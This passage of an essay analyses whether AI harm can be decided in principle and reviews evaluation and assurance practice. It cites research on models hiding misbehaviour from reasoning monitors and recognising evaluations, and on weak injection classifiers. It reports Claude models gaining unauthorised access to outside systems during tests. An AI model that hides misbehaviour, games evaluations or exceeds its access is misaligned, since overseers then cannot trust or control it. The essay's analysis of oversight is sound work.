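Großmann also says Alfonseca and colleagues showed that it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about predicting harm from a program and its input before the program runs. In their model, harm is an explicit operation, so a monitor can recognise and block it when the program is about to perform it. Harmful actions may be very hard to recognise in the real world, but not because of the halting problem.

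The rest of Großmann's case against solvability does not depend on computability. It includes evidence that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to hide misbehaviour, and that classifiers for malicious instructions do little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. These findings could be good reasons for pessimism about current methods, but better methods might avoid these failures.

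Worst-case theorems also do not show how often a test would fail in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30% of the offending programs with 24 instructions. A test that ran each program for 128 steps missed no offending programs of any length. In a second experiment, Pérez-Acle tried eight tests on programs written to do the opposite of what each test predicted within a time limit. Only the test that simulated the program for the whole time limit was ever right. An AI system that writes programs to get past a gatekeeper would resemble the second experiment more than the first.

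## Which assumptions must hold for the limit to apply to an AI system?

An AI system is a program, so theorems about separating programs can apply to it. Whether they do depends on which systems the test must cover and what we require of its answers. The proof that two behaviours are inseparable uses the assumptions in this table. If we drop one, the proof no longer covers every pair of behaviours, and a test may exist.

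| Assumption | Example of what we can do without it |
|---|---|
| The classes include systems that can run the test, or any other program | check every state of a traffic-light controller |
| The classes have precise definitions, and each contains every program with some behaviour | check that a program has no instruction for deleting files |
| The test always answers | run a script in isolation and wait for it to finish |
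| The test makes no mistakes about programs in the two classes | estimate an error rate from a random sample |
| Nothing limits time, memory or input | run every case |
| One test must work for every program in the two classes | prove a theorem about one program |

### Systems that can run the test

The program that defeats a test T runs T on its own code and then does the opposite of what T's answer implies. A perfect test may exist if the systems we want to test are too simple to run it. Consider a traffic-light controller that stores 20 bits and reads 8 bits from its sensors every second. It has about a million states and 256 possible readings in each, so about 268 million possible steps. A laptop can follow all the steps reachable from the initial state in well under an hour and find out whether the lights can ever be green in both directions. The controller could not run this test, which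 needs about a million bits just to mark the states it has reached.

Keeping T's code secret does not have the same effect, because T is wrong about the program that contradicts it whether or not anyone writes that program. Secrecy can still help in practice by making it harder to write a program that T gets wrong.

### Precise definitions of behaviour

We can easily check whether a program contains an instruction for deleting files, because this depends only on its text. If the language has no other way to delete files, a program without that instruction never deletes one. Some programs that contain the instruction never delete a file either.

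The theorem also applies only to precisely defined classes. Nobody has a precise definition of harm, but the limit still holds if people agree on some clear cases. Suppose everyone agrees that a program is harmful if it erases a hospital's records and then finishes, and harmless if it prints "done" and does nothing else. The argument about BranchHarm, which does harm or finishes harmlessly depending on another program's result, shows that no total test separates these two sets. It follows that no total test separates harmful programs from harmless ones under any precise definition that agrees with the clear cases.

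A vague definition does prevent us from proving that a particular system is harmless, since we would have no precise statement to prove.

### Waiting, mistakes and limits

A test that is allowed to run forever can run each script in isolation and approve only those that finish without deleting anything. If a test must always finish and must answer yes or no on every program in both classes, letting it answer "don't know" on other programs does not help. Randomness does not help either if the test must be right with probability above 2/3 on each program in the two classes.

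Allowing mistakes about some programs does help. Any total test for an inseparable pair makes infinitely many mistakes, because we could correct a finite number with a lookup table. We therefore have to limit how often the test is wrong. A test that was wrong about one in a thousand programs from some source would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 3,000 programs drawn at random from that source.

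A sample of 3,000 trials may be far too small to detect rare but serious failures. A system that fails once in a million uses will almost certainly pass every trial, yet it will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

Real systems have limited time, memory and input, so in principle we can find out what they do by running every case. A language model, for example, finishes its answer by producing an end marker, which it might never do, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps, as Melo and colleagues note. They argue for limits that keep checking tractable, and give 2⁸⁰ as an example. A million processors, each checking a billion states per second, would take about 38 years to go through 2⁸⁰ states, so a practical limit would have to be much lower.

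### Checking only the system we build

The theorem does not apply to one fixed yes-or-no question about a single program, because either "always yes" or "always no" is a correct test. People often reply to the limit on these grounds, saying that we need only check the system we build, and the Cambridge reply to Alfonseca and colleagues relies on this point. But finding out which of the two tests is correct may require a proof that nobody has.

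Sometimes a given theory contains no such proof. For example, a 748-state machine halts exactly if the set theory ZF contradicts itself. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. A theory that adds the consistency of ZF as an axiom can prove it, but the same problem arises for a program that searches the new theory for contradictions.

An engineer who writes a program with a proof in mind can usually avoid such cases. This is harder with a neural network, because training sets its parameters automatically without producing a proof, so someone has to find one afterwards, if there is one. Developers also keep replacing their models. If they want one automatic procedure that correctly approves or rejects every model they might ever train, they again need a uniform test, although a fixed limit on the models' size and inputs would keep the problem decidable.

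### Inputs that act as programs

Like BranchHarm, a single AI assistant can be as hard to test as all programs together. Suppose the assistant can run any program it receives and then act on the result. For each program p, we can write this message:

```
Run program p on its own number.
If the result is 0, delete the file.
If the result is 1, finish without deleting anything.
```

We can write the message without knowing what p does. Let K0 be the set of programs that return 0 on their own number, and K1 the set of programs that return 1. A total test that separated the messages that lead to a deletion from those that let the assistant finish without deleting anything would also separate K0 from K1. The two kinds of message are therefore recursively inseparable, even though there is only one assistant.

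This assistant deletes files when asked, so we know that it can. Determining which messages lead to a deletion is harder, and a filter that screens messages before they reach the assistant has to do this. If the filter always reaches a decision, it must either let through some message that leads to a deletion or block some message that would have let the assistant finish harmlessly. It can avoid the first error by blocking every message that contains a program, but this makes the assistant less useful.

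The argument requires that the assistant act on the results, not just display them, and that programs have unlimited time. If the assistant stops every program after a minute, the filter can run the program in isolation for a minute and see what it returns. The timed version of the self-referential argument shows that a filter that must answer in much less than a minute will still be wrong about some messages, provided that a message can contain the filter's own code.

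### Are language models universal?

An assistant that passes programs to an ordinary interpreter can run any program, apart from limits on time and memory. Whether a language model can do the interpreter's work itself is a separate question. A model reads a limited number of tokens, called its context window, and produces the next one. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model that always gives the same output for the same window is equivalent to a finite automaton. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens has about 10^4,698,970 possible contents, which is still a finite number. The model can be universal only if it has access to unlimited storage.

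Schuurmans provided this storage as a dictionary outside the model. A short program repeatedly takes the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in the stored values it refers to, sends it to the model, and stores any values assigned in the model's output. To keep this program from doing the main computation itself, Schuurmans limited it to text processing that a finite automaton can do. The model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

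Each state has one prompt, in which only the symbol read from the tape can vary, so at most 30 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans could therefore establish that the simulation is exact by checking a short list of outputs, without understanding the rest of the model's behaviour. The initial contents of the tape serve as programs. For this one model, with its fixed prompts, no total test separates the tapes that lead to a result of 0 from those that lead to 1.

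Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used the text itself as storage instead of the dictionary. The text is a long string that works as a queue, so at each step the model reads from the front, its output goes to the end, and the reading position moves forward by one symbol. They translated the same Turing machine into 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols, where each rule gives the output for a pair of symbols. With a single system prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

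The model must sometimes output two symbols instead of one. Otherwise the string could never grow, and the system could do no more than a machine whose memory is as long as its input.

People do not normally use language models in this way, and the method is extremely slow. In Schuurmans and colleagues' construction, moving a marker one place to the right in a string of 100 symbols takes 980,201 steps. A computer also has to store the string, which may be far longer than the context window.

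Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, instead let the context window grow. They proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size that simulates it, as long as the window is long enough. Up to a constant factor, a transformer with a window of s tokens can solve the same yes-or-no problems as a Turing machine with s tape cells, so a fixed window gives the transformer a fixed amount of memory. If the machine runs for longer, the transformer has to generate more tokens but does not need a longer window.

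The parameters of Li and Wang's transformer stay the same as the window grows, but its position encoding changes according to a formula. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the whole transformer fixed and reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision is universal, even if it can write out its reasoning before it answers. In long inputs, the rounded position codes begin to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. The transformer then cannot give a different answer for every number of repetitions of the same text, which it would need to do to compute sums like 1 + 1 + 1 of any length.

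Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last, changes the final scores of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

This bound shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer. The answer to a long sum can depend on a single digit, so the transformer cannot always keep a fixed margin between the scores of the right token and the next best one. But Qiao and colleagues also proved that finite-precision transformers become universal as parts of an agent that has memory and simple tools and calls them in a loop.

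Whether a language model is universal therefore depends on the system around it. Deployed systems have limited context windows, storage and running time, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. An agent that can save files and run code comes much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions than a model that answers one short question. Raising the agent's limits also makes it harder to check every case.

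In verification, no total program can decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one input. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), fixing the number of bits used in the arithmetic makes the question decidable for some classes of transformers, but answering it may still take a great deal of computation.

### Programs that carry a proof

We can require each program to come with a proof that it meets a specification, instead of testing it after it is written. Checking a proof is mechanical and always finishes, so a checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs always gives a result. If the theory used for the proofs proves only true statements, the checker never accepts a program that violates the specification. This does not contradict the theorem, because the checker also rejects some programs that meet the specification.

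Some of these programs have no proof to supply. Let s be a program that goes through all proofs in the theory and deletes a file if it finds a proof that s never deletes one. If the theory proves only true statements, the search never succeeds, so s never deletes a file, but the theory cannot prove this.

The programs that provably meet a requirement form a c.e. set, since we can go through all proofs and list each program that one of them shows to meet it. The requirement determines what we lose by using only these programs.

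If we require every program to finish, we lose some computable functions. Higuchi gives a short proof for functions whose outputs are 0 or 1. We list the permitted programs and let h(n) be 0 if program number n returns 1 on input n, and 1 otherwise. Every permitted program finishes, so h is total and computable. But h(n) differs from the output of program number n on input n, so no program on the list computes h. The same argument applies to any language in which every program finishes, as long as an ordinary program can list and run all the language's programs.

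For Loop programs, and for programs that Peano arithmetic can prove total, the missing functions take extremely long to compute. Suppose a program computed a missing function h within b(n) steps, where a permitted program computes b. Adding a counter that stops the program after b(n) steps would give us a permitted program for h, which is impossible. So for every such b, any program for h takes more than b(n) steps on some inputs. We are unlikely to need these functions in practice, though writing a permitted program and its proof may take more work.

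If the requirement is never to take certain actions, we may be able to enforce it without losing any compliant behaviour. Suppose a total program can check each action just before it happens and tell whether it is forbidden. We can add this check to every program and block the forbidden actions. All the resulting programs comply, and those that already complied behave as before, only more slowly.

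AI systems can now write large proofs that a separate program checks, so we do not have to trust the system that wrote them. But people still have to specify what the proof should establish. If we require only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. We must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. For an AI system, people must define the effects to avoid and describe whatever the system can affect. A proof is only as useful as the requirement it establishes because, as Melo and colleagues point out, we can also modify a system so that it is provably misaligned.

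### What limits assurance today

Developers of the most capable AI systems have no proof that their systems are safe, so they argue from evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes such an argument about misalignment in particular models. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This argument does not require a test that works for all programs.

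The report lists four limitations of this argument, and undecidability is not among them. Models may have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger. They may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

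Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

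These criticisms concern the strength of the evidence. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better there than in real use, so good results may tell us little. Such a model partly resembles the program that contradicts a test, but it does not need the test's code and only has to detect some difference between evaluations and ordinary work. In its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) mainly disagreed about how well the alignment assessment could detect problems, partly because the model might have recognised the evaluations.

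An investigation can also miss something because it leaves out some of the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that staff found later while gathering material for METR.

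Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Every transcript is finite, and a simple program can check it for web addresses, so undecidability does not explain why the earlier search missed an incident.

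Even with access to confidential information, evaluators may struggle to interpret what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because releasing it might help other AI developers. Outside readers therefore cannot judge how well that evidence supports the conclusions.
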